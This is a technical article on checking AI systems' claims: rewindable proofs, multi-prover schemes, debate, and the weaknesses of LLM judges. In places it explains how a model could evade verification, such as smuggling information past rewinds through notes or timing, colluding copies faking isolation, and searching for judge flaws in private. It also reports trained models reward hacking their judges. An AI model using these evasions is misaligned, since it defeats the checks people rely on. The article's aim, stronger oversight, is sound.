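In autumn 2026 Guan and colleagues found another way to hold the prover to its answers. An AI model is software, so a verifier that controls the computer it runs on can save the model's state and restore it later. They call a protocol that uses this ability a rewindable interactive proof, or RIP. It reverses the roles in the attack where a prover resets the verifier.

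The definition treats the prover as a function that takes the statement and the verifier's messages so far and returns the next reply. The verifier may query it on any sequence of messages, which has the same effect as restoring a snapshot and sending a different message. If the prover tosses coins, the snapshot must include them. The soundness error is the highest probability with which any such function, however hard to compute, gets a false statement accepted.

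In the clause-and-variable test, the verifier can now replace the two provers with one model. The verifier picks a clause and asks the model for the value of its first variable. It then restores the model to its state before the question and asks for the second variable, and does the same for the third. The restored model has no memory of the earlier questions, so its answer about one variable can't depend on which others the verifier asked about. Its answers amount to one fixed choice of values, so if at most 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied at once, it passes with probability at most 7/8, compared with 23/24 for two isolated provers. Bringing the error below 2⁻⁴⁰ now takes 208 runs instead of 652.

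The same trick works for any protocol in which the prover writes out long strings and the verifier reads a few places in them. The prover computes a string but doesn't send it. Each time the verifier needs to read a place, it resets the prover to the moment when the string was complete and asks only for what is written there. Each reply depends only on the place and on what happened before that moment, so the replies match what the verifier would read from a string written down in advance. The soundness error is therefore the same as if the prover had sent the whole string.

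| What keeps the string fixed | What the verifier relies on | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A tree of hashes | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Soundness only against bounded provers |
| A second prover | The provers can't talk | A larger soundness error |
| A restored snapshot | The prover remembers nothing from after the snapshot | Control of the prover's computer |

### Two provers can imitate one that rewinds

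Guan and colleagues prove that RIPs and multi-prover proofs can establish the same statements. To turn a multi-prover proof into an RIP, the verifier has one model play every prover and restores the model before each part. This conversion doesn't change the soundness error.

The other direction costs something. Suppose an RIP has soundness error e and the verifier makes q queries. With two isolated provers, the verifier puts all q queries to the first, then picks one at random, puts it to the second, and rejects if the answers differ. The second prover's answers define a rewindable prover. If the first prover always agrees with it, the verifier accepts with probability at most e. If the first prover departs from it anywhere, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/q. The error of the two-prover version is therefore at most

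1 − (1 − e)/q.

If the verifier asks for three variables and at most 7/8 of the clauses can be satisfied at once, then e = 7/8 and q = 3, and the bound is 23/24. The clause-and-variable test, in which the verifier also tells the first prover the clause, has the same bound. The loss is larger with more queries. For example, if e = 1/3 and q = 100, the two-prover error is about 0.993. Reducing the error to 2⁻⁴⁰ then takes 26 runs with rewinding and about 4,100 with two provers.

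Ben-Or and colleagues described a version of their model in which the provers are a memoryless oracle and every query contains the whole conversation so far. They credited the observation to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser, and warned that this version doesn't work for zero-knowledge, because the provers have to check that the conversation really took place. A verifier that can rewind the prover can often recover its secret, as an extractor does. This matters little if the prover is a model that the verifier is running.

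### The protocol and its guarantee

Guan and colleagues' main protocol checks a robust computation that consults an oracle:

1. The prover carries out the computation, records every step and every oracle answer, and encodes the record so that changing any part of it changes the encoding in many places.
2. The verifier checks, by reading a few places, that the encoding is close to that of a valid record leading to the claimed result.
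3. The verifier picks some oracle queries at random, recovers the recorded questions and answers with the prover's help, and puts the same questions to the oracle.

For ε = 0.1, the third step takes 18 queries. If the result is wrong, the verifier can fail to notice for three reasons: the record is invalid but passes the second step (probability at most 1/12), the prover misleads the verifier while the verifier recovers the answers (at most 1/12), or all the sampled answers are right (at most 1/6). The total probability is therefore at most 1/3. To reduce it, the verifier repeats the protocol, restoring the prover to its initial state before each run so that the runs are independent.

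The bound holds against provers with unlimited computing power. After the verifier has read the description of the computation once, its work grows only with the lengths of the input and output and with 1/ε, apart from logarithmic factors. The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. In Chen and colleagues' proof, the verifier's work also grows with the depth of the computation, and their hash-based version is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

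### Memory that the verifier doesn't rewind

Guan and colleagues warn that soundness fails if a cheating prover has access to outside storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. Suppose the verifier asks one model about the three variables of a clause, and no two clauses of the formula use the same three. A model with a notes file could write down each variable as the verifier asks about it, so the file would act like the channel between two provers. At the third question, the file would show which clause the verifier picked, and the model could pass every time by giving the last variable a value that satisfies the clause.

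Many AI agents are built to keep notes, call outside tools and work with other instances, all of which can carry information past a restore. Even a clock might, since the model could reply quickly to one question and slowly to another, then use the time after the restore to estimate which question it had been asked. The definition excludes all this by making each reply a function of the conversation alone, so the operator has to ensure this holds for the real system.

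If the verifier saves time by restoring the same snapshot on several computers and asking its questions simultaneously, the restored copies are separate provers and must not be able to communicate with each other.

### What the experiments measured

Guan and colleagues tested the efficiency of their protocol on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle is a small classifier that identifies the correct digit 59.4% of the time from only six pixels of an image. The computation runs the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and checks whether more than half of the outputs favour a given digit. A single run of the protocol has a soundness error of about 2⁻⁴⁰.

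| Views of the image | Verifier's oracle queries | Verifier's time, relative to direct evaluation | Prover's time, relative to direct evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | about 7,000 times | about 4,800 times |
| about 1 million | 76 | 4 times | 65 times |
| about 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times | 59 times |

The number of queries barely changes because it depends on ε, which stays between 0.30 and 0.32. The verifier becomes faster than direct evaluation at about seven million views. This comparison disadvantages the protocol because the classifier's verdicts were computed in advance, and looking one up takes less than a billionth of a second. If every query were a call to a large model or a question to a person, the verifier would be faster than direct evaluation on far smaller computations.

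Guan and colleagues call this a proof of concept and list several weaknesses. They kept only images for which the 256-view computation was right and at least 1/8-robust, so the results don't show that ordinary tasks are robust. They picked the views at random, whereas an opponent might pick misleading ones. The verifier could also estimate a simple majority without a prover, by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The prover would be useful if later queries depended on earlier answers, but none do here.

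They also don't count the work of saving and restoring a snapshot. Their prover is an ordinary program, but restoring a large model means copying its working state, and the protocol does this before every query.

In a second experiment, they used rewinding in place of the hash tree in Flock, a recent system that produces short one-message proofs about batches of hash computations. The prover became 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, taking 10.6 seconds instead of 19.8 for the largest batch. Part of the gain comes from a lower security setting. Flock aims for 128 bits of security because a prover that derives its coins from a public hash can retry in private. A rewound prover gets one attempt per run, and the verifier sees any failure, so Guan and colleagues consider 40 bits enough. That is reasonable if the verifier runs a limited number of sessions, since the chances of error add up across sessions.

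### Debate needs provers that disagree

In a multi-prover proof, the verifier assumes the provers will cheat together. Debate instead assumes they are opponents. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a game that one debater can win only if the other loses. With optimal play, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas without a debate it could settle only questions in NP.

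In a debate, the judge relies on the opponent to find mistakes. In the protocol where the verifier pays for a computation and checks it by halving it until one step is left, the verifier picks each half at random, so it can easily miss a single wrong step. In a debate about the same computation, the opponent chooses which half to dispute, and an opponent trying to win always picks the half with the mistake.

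If the two debaters collude, the opponent picks a correct half every time. The judge then checks a correct step and always accepts the wrong result, so the judge would do better to pick the halves at random.

Copies of one model are evenly matched, so a debate between them avoids the worry that a stronger liar will beat a weaker truth-teller. But copies may be more likely to collude. In a multi-prover proof, planning in advance doesn't harm soundness, and the copies need a way to communicate during the proof to cheat. In debate, a shared plan is enough, and the copies don't even have to agree on one if their shared weights lead both to prefer that the false answer wins. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to avoid debate, which requires both models to have the right incentives and one of them to be truthful.

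### Questioning a copy of the opponent

Restoring a copy also has a use in debate. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what a team at OpenAI learned from debates it ran between people in 2019. Dishonest debaters could exploit an ambiguous word by changing its meaning from one part of an argument to another.

For example, a debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10. It counts three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). If the opponent attacks either count, the debater picks the meaning of "between" that makes that count correct.

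Cross-examination prevents this. The opponent may question a copy of the debater as it was at an earlier point and show the judge the answer. The opponent asks one copy whether "between 0 and 5" includes 5, and another whether "between 5 and 10" does. Neither copy knows which count the opponent will attack. If both say yes, the total counts 5 twice. If either says no, the corresponding count is wrong. A person can't be restored to an earlier state, so in human debates a teammate who has read the debater's notes up to that point can answer instead.

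Cross-examination raises the power of debate with optimal play from PSPACE to NEXP, the same class that two isolated provers can handle. Like the two-prover result, this depends on isolation, because a debater that could send a message to its earlier copy could tell the copy which answer to give. An honest debater and its copy may also answer an obscure question differently, so a judge that treats every mismatch as a lie will sometimes penalize honest debaters.

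Letting a debater question the copies doesn't prevent collusion, since a debater that wants its opponent to win won't ask awkward questions. The judge could question the copies itself, but that would be closer to a multi-prover proof, and the judge would have to know what to ask.

### Do copies coordinate without messages?

There is some evidence that language models can coordinate without communicating. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 models on questions where the aim is to give the same answer as an unseen partner. People do this by looking for an answer that stands out. For example, when asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as their partner, many people say 1, 50 or 100.

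The models answered 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham, 90 times each, with the options in three orders. Aharon and colleagues measured how likely two randomly chosen players were to agree and multiplied this by the number of options, so random guessing scores about 1. If there are ten options, and five out of ten players choose the same one while the other five all choose different ones, the score is 2.2.

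When told simply to pick an answer, the models agreed with each other more than people did. When told to coordinate, they did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham questions, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Asking them for the most culturally relevant option raised their scores to human level or above.

Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. Letting a model reason for longer didn't help. One model sometimes wrote a long analysis and then chose whichever option came first, even though the order was random. This suggests that much of the agreement comes from the models being alike rather than from working out what a partner will do. If so, copies might end up on the same side in a debate without either intending to collude.

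The experiment doesn't go that far, however, because its models were trying to match a partner on harmless questions and weren't rewarded for beating each other or deceiving a judge. A debater trained to win has a reason to attack its copy's mistakes, and the experiment doesn't show whether a shared preference would outweigh that. The result doesn't affect multi-prover proofs or RIPs, because their bounds already assume that the provers have the best possible joint plan.

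For those protocols, the danger is that the copies might communicate. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages. A verifier that relies on isolation therefore needs a way to check it. It could slip in formulas that it knows to be unsatisfiable, such as the one with eight clauses. Isolated copies would pass 1,000 runs in a row of the clause-and-variable test on that formula with probability at most about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, so a perfect record would reveal that the copies were communicating. But communicating copies that suspected a trap could deliberately fail about one run in 24 to match the record of isolated provers.

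## What changes when the same AI judge checks every session?

A protocol's verifier errs when its random coin tosses happen to favor a cheating prover, and it tosses new coins in the next session. An AI judge (a language model that decides whether to accept a claim) errs because of its weights, which stay the same from session to session. The s × e bound on false acceptances therefore fails if developers use the judge's error rate on ordinary cases as e, which is usually the only rate they know.

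### What a 1% error rate can hide

Suppose two judges each have a 1% chance of accepting a randomly chosen false claim. Judge A errs at random, so it accepts any given false claim with probability 1% each time it checks that claim. Judge B always accepts the same 1% of false claims and always rejects the rest.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong acceptances in a test of 10,000 random false claims | about 100 | about 100 |
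| Chance of accepting one particular false claim three times in a row | one in a million | 0 or 1, depending on the claim |
| Wrong acceptances in 1,000 sessions with a prover that knows the judge's flaws | about 10 | 1,000 |

Judge A has a soundness error of 1% and judge B has a soundness error of 100%, but they get the same score on a test that shows each claim once.

A prover that doesn't know judge B's flaws can search for one. Trying random claims takes 100 attempts on average, and at least one of 300 attempts succeeds with probability 95%. Instances of one AI model can split the search, and all of them can use the first flaw that any of them finds. If the flaw is that judge B accepts some style of argument too easily, it may work for many false claims. A run of 99 rejections might alert the verifier, but the prover can avoid this if it can download the judge and search in private.

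Hammond and Adam-Day distinguish a learned verifier's expected loss, which is an average over cases, from its worst-case loss. They would ideally minimise the worst-case loss in safety-critical systems, but they describe learning to do so as a challenge. A test set shows only the worst case among its own examples. A judge that makes no mistakes on 10,000 random false claims probably has an error rate below 0.03%, but that could still mean up to 300,000 mistakes per billion false claims.

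Real judges fall between A and B. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges compare the same pairs of answers repeatedly on 29 tasks, at a setting that lets their output vary. On average the verdict flipped about 14% of the time, but on many tasks it never flipped. Repeating the question therefore helps only on some tasks.

A consistent verdict can also be wrong. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Qwen 3 8B was the most consistent judge, scoring 0.992 for giving the same verdict when asked again, but it was also among the judges most swayed by the order of the answers.

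### Empty answers that pass

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report finding a flaw of this kind when a training run failed. They were using reinforcement learning, in which a judge compares a model's answers with reference answers and training makes the accepted ones more likely. The model's answers shrank to stock phrases of fewer than 30 tokens (pieces of words) that introduced a solution without giving one, and the judge kept accepting them.

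Zhao and colleagues then gave 12 judges ten fixed strings with no content, such as opening phrases and punctuation marks, as answers to questions from five collections. The judges could see the correct answers, so they should have rejected every string.

| Judge | Accuracy on an ordinary test of judges | Empty answers accepted, average | Empty answers accepted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
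| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |

The judges' ordinary accuracy differs by about three points, but their average rate of accepting empty answers ranges from 6% to 81%. The worst case is the highest such rate for any one string on any one collection.

Zhao and colleagues also had two of the judges reason in writing, and took a majority vote over five runs of each. The average rate fell from 67% to 51% for the larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, but rose from 13% to 40% for the smaller one, Qwen2.5-7B. The test doesn't separate the effect of voting from the effect of reasoning, but voting alone can easily raise the rate. If a judge accepts an empty answer 70% of the time, a majority of five runs accepts it 84% of the time.

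These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may reject these strings. But 2026 studies found other flaws. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent in training learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the judge and caused false acceptances. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to add formatting clutter. Its score from the judge rose sharply, while its accuracy on test problems peaked early.

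A prover can even exploit a judge without any change to the prover's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that improved an AI agent by rewriting its instructions and keeping whatever scored well. The program found that the judge relied heavily on certain keywords, so it added an instruction to begin every explanation with a fixed passage full of them. The scores rose, though the passage added no meaning.

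### Learning from the judge's verdicts

Training a model on a judge's verdicts resembles letting a prover see the accept bit repeatedly. In the toy scheme where the verifier reused 128 secret coins, the prover needed only 128 accept bits to learn them all, and a training run supplies many more verdicts than that.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) studied what a model does with this information by planting known flaws in a perfect checker. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers. Training with the perfect checker raised two models from about 20% correct answers to 90%. A full run used 500 steps of 256 answers each, or 128,000 verdicts.

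When the checker made random mistakes, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as good. The same happened when it consistently rejected certain correct answers, because the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other found a way to fool the program that detected the language.

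Consistent false acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted answers that were only roughly right, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50, and the models stopped improving. In another experiment, the checker accepted any answer that contained a certain word. The models levelled off below their usual accuracy with one choice of word, but fell almost to zero with another, because that word tended to appear when they wrote code and made up its output.

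The checker's initial error rate didn't predict how much it would harm the models. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers the checker accepted by limiting it to errors on one side of the correct number. The checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse because training pushed them in one direction.

Training against real judges shows the same pattern, though their flaws are more complex than a planted one. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A single judge marked each answer against a checklist, and a panel of three stronger models later marked the same answers. Mahmoud and colleagues then counted the checklist items that the training judge had newly begun to credit but all three panel members rejected.

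| Training judge | Subject | Items wrongly credited before training | New credits the panel rejected, early in training | New credits the panel rejected, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 10.3% | 39% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 19.8% | 63% | 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21% throughout | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 5.5% | 19–28% throughout | 19–28% throughout |

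The figures from before training are shares of all checklist items, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. They still show that an audit before training can reveal little about what a model will learn. The panel may be wrong, and the true rates are probably higher because only a unanimous rejection counts.

A stronger judge helped but didn't solve the problem. Even after training with the strong judge, models that compared the answers without the checklist preferred the untrained model's answers. The trained model's answers covered more of the checklist items but were less accurate and less concise.

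*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also finds, across 12 pairings of a judge with a model in training, that better judges are fooled less deeply. Those pairings are too few to show whether the judge's own quality matters more than its lead over the model.

An audit of the verifier can also go out of date when the prover is replaced by a stronger model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that one verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

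The parallel with the accept bit has limits. In the toy scheme, the prover must learn a hidden string before it can cheat reliably. A judge has no hidden string. When it accepts a wrong answer, the prover has already cheated successfully, and training then makes that answer more likely.

Training is also a weaker attack than the best possible one, because it mostly strengthens behaviors the model already has. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, a rare habit that usually went with wrong answers disappeared before the model could learn that the checker rewarded it. A judge that holds up through one training run may still have flaws that a more deliberate search would find.

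Changing the key after each rejection repairs the protocol, but this fix doesn't carry over to AI judges either. About 80% of the answers from Egashira and colleagues' models were wrong at the start, so the developers would have needed a new judge for most answers.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for training with a fixed, imperfect verifier. No method that uses only the record of the verifier's feedback can guarantee fewer accepted errors while preserving the correct answers, so any remedy needs information from another source. In a simple case, a correct answer and a wrong one that the verifier accepted have the same verdict in the record.

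### A judge that always gives the same verdict

If a judge's settings are fixed so that its output doesn't vary, it behaves like a verifier that the prover can restart with the same random coins. The prover can keep changing its case until the judge accepts it, and the judge will then accept that version every time.

The attack carries over to AI judges, but the repair does not. A protocol with few rounds can remain sound despite restarts if the verifier generates its coins by applying a secret function to the conversation, because the protocol is already sound when the coins are fresh. An AI judge has no such guarantee. Fresh randomness leaves its fixed errors in place, as the verdicts that never flipped show.

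Randomness in the judge's verdicts can help the prover. If a judge accepts a particular false claim 20% of the time, a prover that submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting it accepted at least once. The verifier can prevent this by storing its verdict on each text and reusing it if the same text is submitted again. *AgentTune* (2026), a system for training AI agents, stores its judge's scores in this way. But the prover may get a new verdict by changing one word.

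### Different models, the same mistakes

A judge may also accept wrong answers from a prover that isn't trying to cheat if the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. On another set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

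Suppose a prover and a judge each get 10% of four-option questions wrong. If their errors are independent, the judge accepts about 3% of the prover's wrong answers because it makes the same mistake. But if the judge is wrong on half of the questions the prover gets wrong, and picks the same option as the prover 60% of the time when it is, it accepts 30% of the prover's wrong answers.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two good models agree often just by being right. The basic formula is

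(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

For example, two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually match on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this measure by counting different wrong answers as disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to each option.

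In one study, nine AI judges decided whether free-text answers from 39 models were right, without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of answers from a smaller Qwen model as right, and 67% of answers from a Llama model. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

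Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues also found that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable. They point out that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and found a correlation without showing what causes it.

### Checking a random sample

Four remedies might help, and each is meant to restore a different premise of the argument for many sessions. Hidden random checks make the chance of a false acceptance depend on the verifier's coins again. Suppose that after the prover has fixed an answer, the verifier sends it to a reliable checker with probability 0.1. The verifier then accepts any given false claim with probability at most 0.9, whatever flaws the judge has.

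If the verifier checks one answer in ten at random, the soundness error is 0.9, which is poor but known. If sessions run one after another and the verifier stops dealing with a prover it has caught, the expected number of false acceptances is at most 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Checking one answer in a hundred raises this bound to 99. Both bounds hold only if the checker does not share the judge's flaws and the prover cannot tell which answers the verifier will check.

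The closest measurement comes from Egashira and colleagues, who used the perfect checker for some training steps and the flawed one for the rest. They alternated on a regular schedule, so this wasn't a test of hidden checks. Using the perfect checker every tenth step was mostly enough when the flaw had only stopped the models from improving, but models that the flaw had ruined needed it every second step.

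In most cases the models still learned to trigger the flaw. They combined the trigger with correct reasoning, so the flawed checker accepted everything and only the training steps that used the perfect checker still taught them to be right. If the developers had then stopped using the perfect checker, the reward would no longer have discouraged wrong answers.

### Changing the judge

A verifier can switch between judges so that what the prover learned in one session is useless in the next, but this works only if the judges have different flaws. AgentTune picks the judge's instructions at random on each call so that a model can't adapt to one wording. But Zhao and colleagues found that judges accepted empty answers under different instructions, which suggests that such flaws are largely in the weights. If a flaw appears under eight out of ten sets of instructions, a prover that exploits it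 still succeeds 80% of the time.

Retraining the judge is meant to lower e itself. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 answers, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled them all as wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on these and 160,000 ordinary examples. The trained model accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, compared with 12.6% before training as a judge and 1.1% after training on the ordinary examples alone. Its worst acceptance rate was 2.9%, and its ordinary accuracy was 94.5%, about the same as without the extra examples.

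The ten test strings were not in the training data, so the judge had learned something more general than a list. But people had already found these strings, and a prover trained against the new judge might find others. In *Gaia2*, adding one check on the style of the agent's messages stopped the code trick and prevented further hacking in later experiments.

A more demanding test is to freeze the retrained judge and let a new prover attack it. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) did this with small neural networks. Under attack, almost everything accepted by a judge that had trained against a prover trying to mislead it was still correct. Another judge had trained with a cooperative prover, and in one experiment nothing it accepted under attack was correct.

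*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) proves when such a game produces a sound verifier. The verifier must choose its strategy first, and that strategy must be the best available when the provers respond as well as they can. Under the theorem's assumptions, a strategy meets this condition exactly when it is complete and sound. But training may not reach such a strategy, because it tests the verifier only against the attacks its provers find.

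Developers can also retrain the judge continually on the outputs of the model it judges. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computer screens, describes a system that does this. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable when a model trains against it for a long time is still an open problem.

### Adding more judges

A panel of judges helps if their errors are independent. Two judges that each accept 1% of false claims would then both accept only 0.01% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.21, they both accept about 0.22%, which is 22 times as many.

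Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges. A common formula for the number of independent judges that a panel is worth is

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ),

where K is the number of judges and ρ is their average correlation. For K = 10 and ρ = 0.21 this gives 3.5, as Hossain and colleagues report. With that correlation, even a million judges would be worth fewer than five. The correlation was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) puts the value of its nine-judge panel at about 2.2 votes and finds that no way of weighting the judges can recover a third.

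Several other studies from 2026 find that panels add little accuracy:

- In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three reached 89.61%, against 89.55% for the best single judge.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model knew the answer to 98.4% of them, but models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.
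- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looked at 83 confident errors by a different kind of judge. A panel of three language models made the same error in 82 of them.

These errors occur on ordinary questions, and a prover that trains against the whole panel can do more damage. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined verdicts of several judges. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but late in training it kept rising while the model's accuracy on school maths problems fell. Fewer false claims pass a panel, but a prover can still succeed by finding one that passes every time.

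### Comparing answers across sessions

A verifier can also compare answers from separate sessions, as in a multi-prover proof. This brings back the assumption that the provers are isolated, and the judge doesn't need to know which answer is true. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies a method called peer prediction to language models. A judge predicts one participant's answer, then predicts it again after reading another participant's answer. The second participant gets a higher score if its answer improved the prediction.

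The method is based on the idea that truthful answers contain information about the world, so they help predict what other informed people will say. The judge must be honest, but it can be weak and easy to fool. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* reports that the method works and resists deception.

The method relies on the participants having separate reasons for their answers. Instances of one model that share a misconception will give the same wrong answer. Each one's answer then helps predict the others', so they can earn high scores without communicating. Using models from different companies helps less than one might expect because they often choose the same wrong option. A verifier that compares answers therefore still has to check some of them against a source that isn't a similar model.
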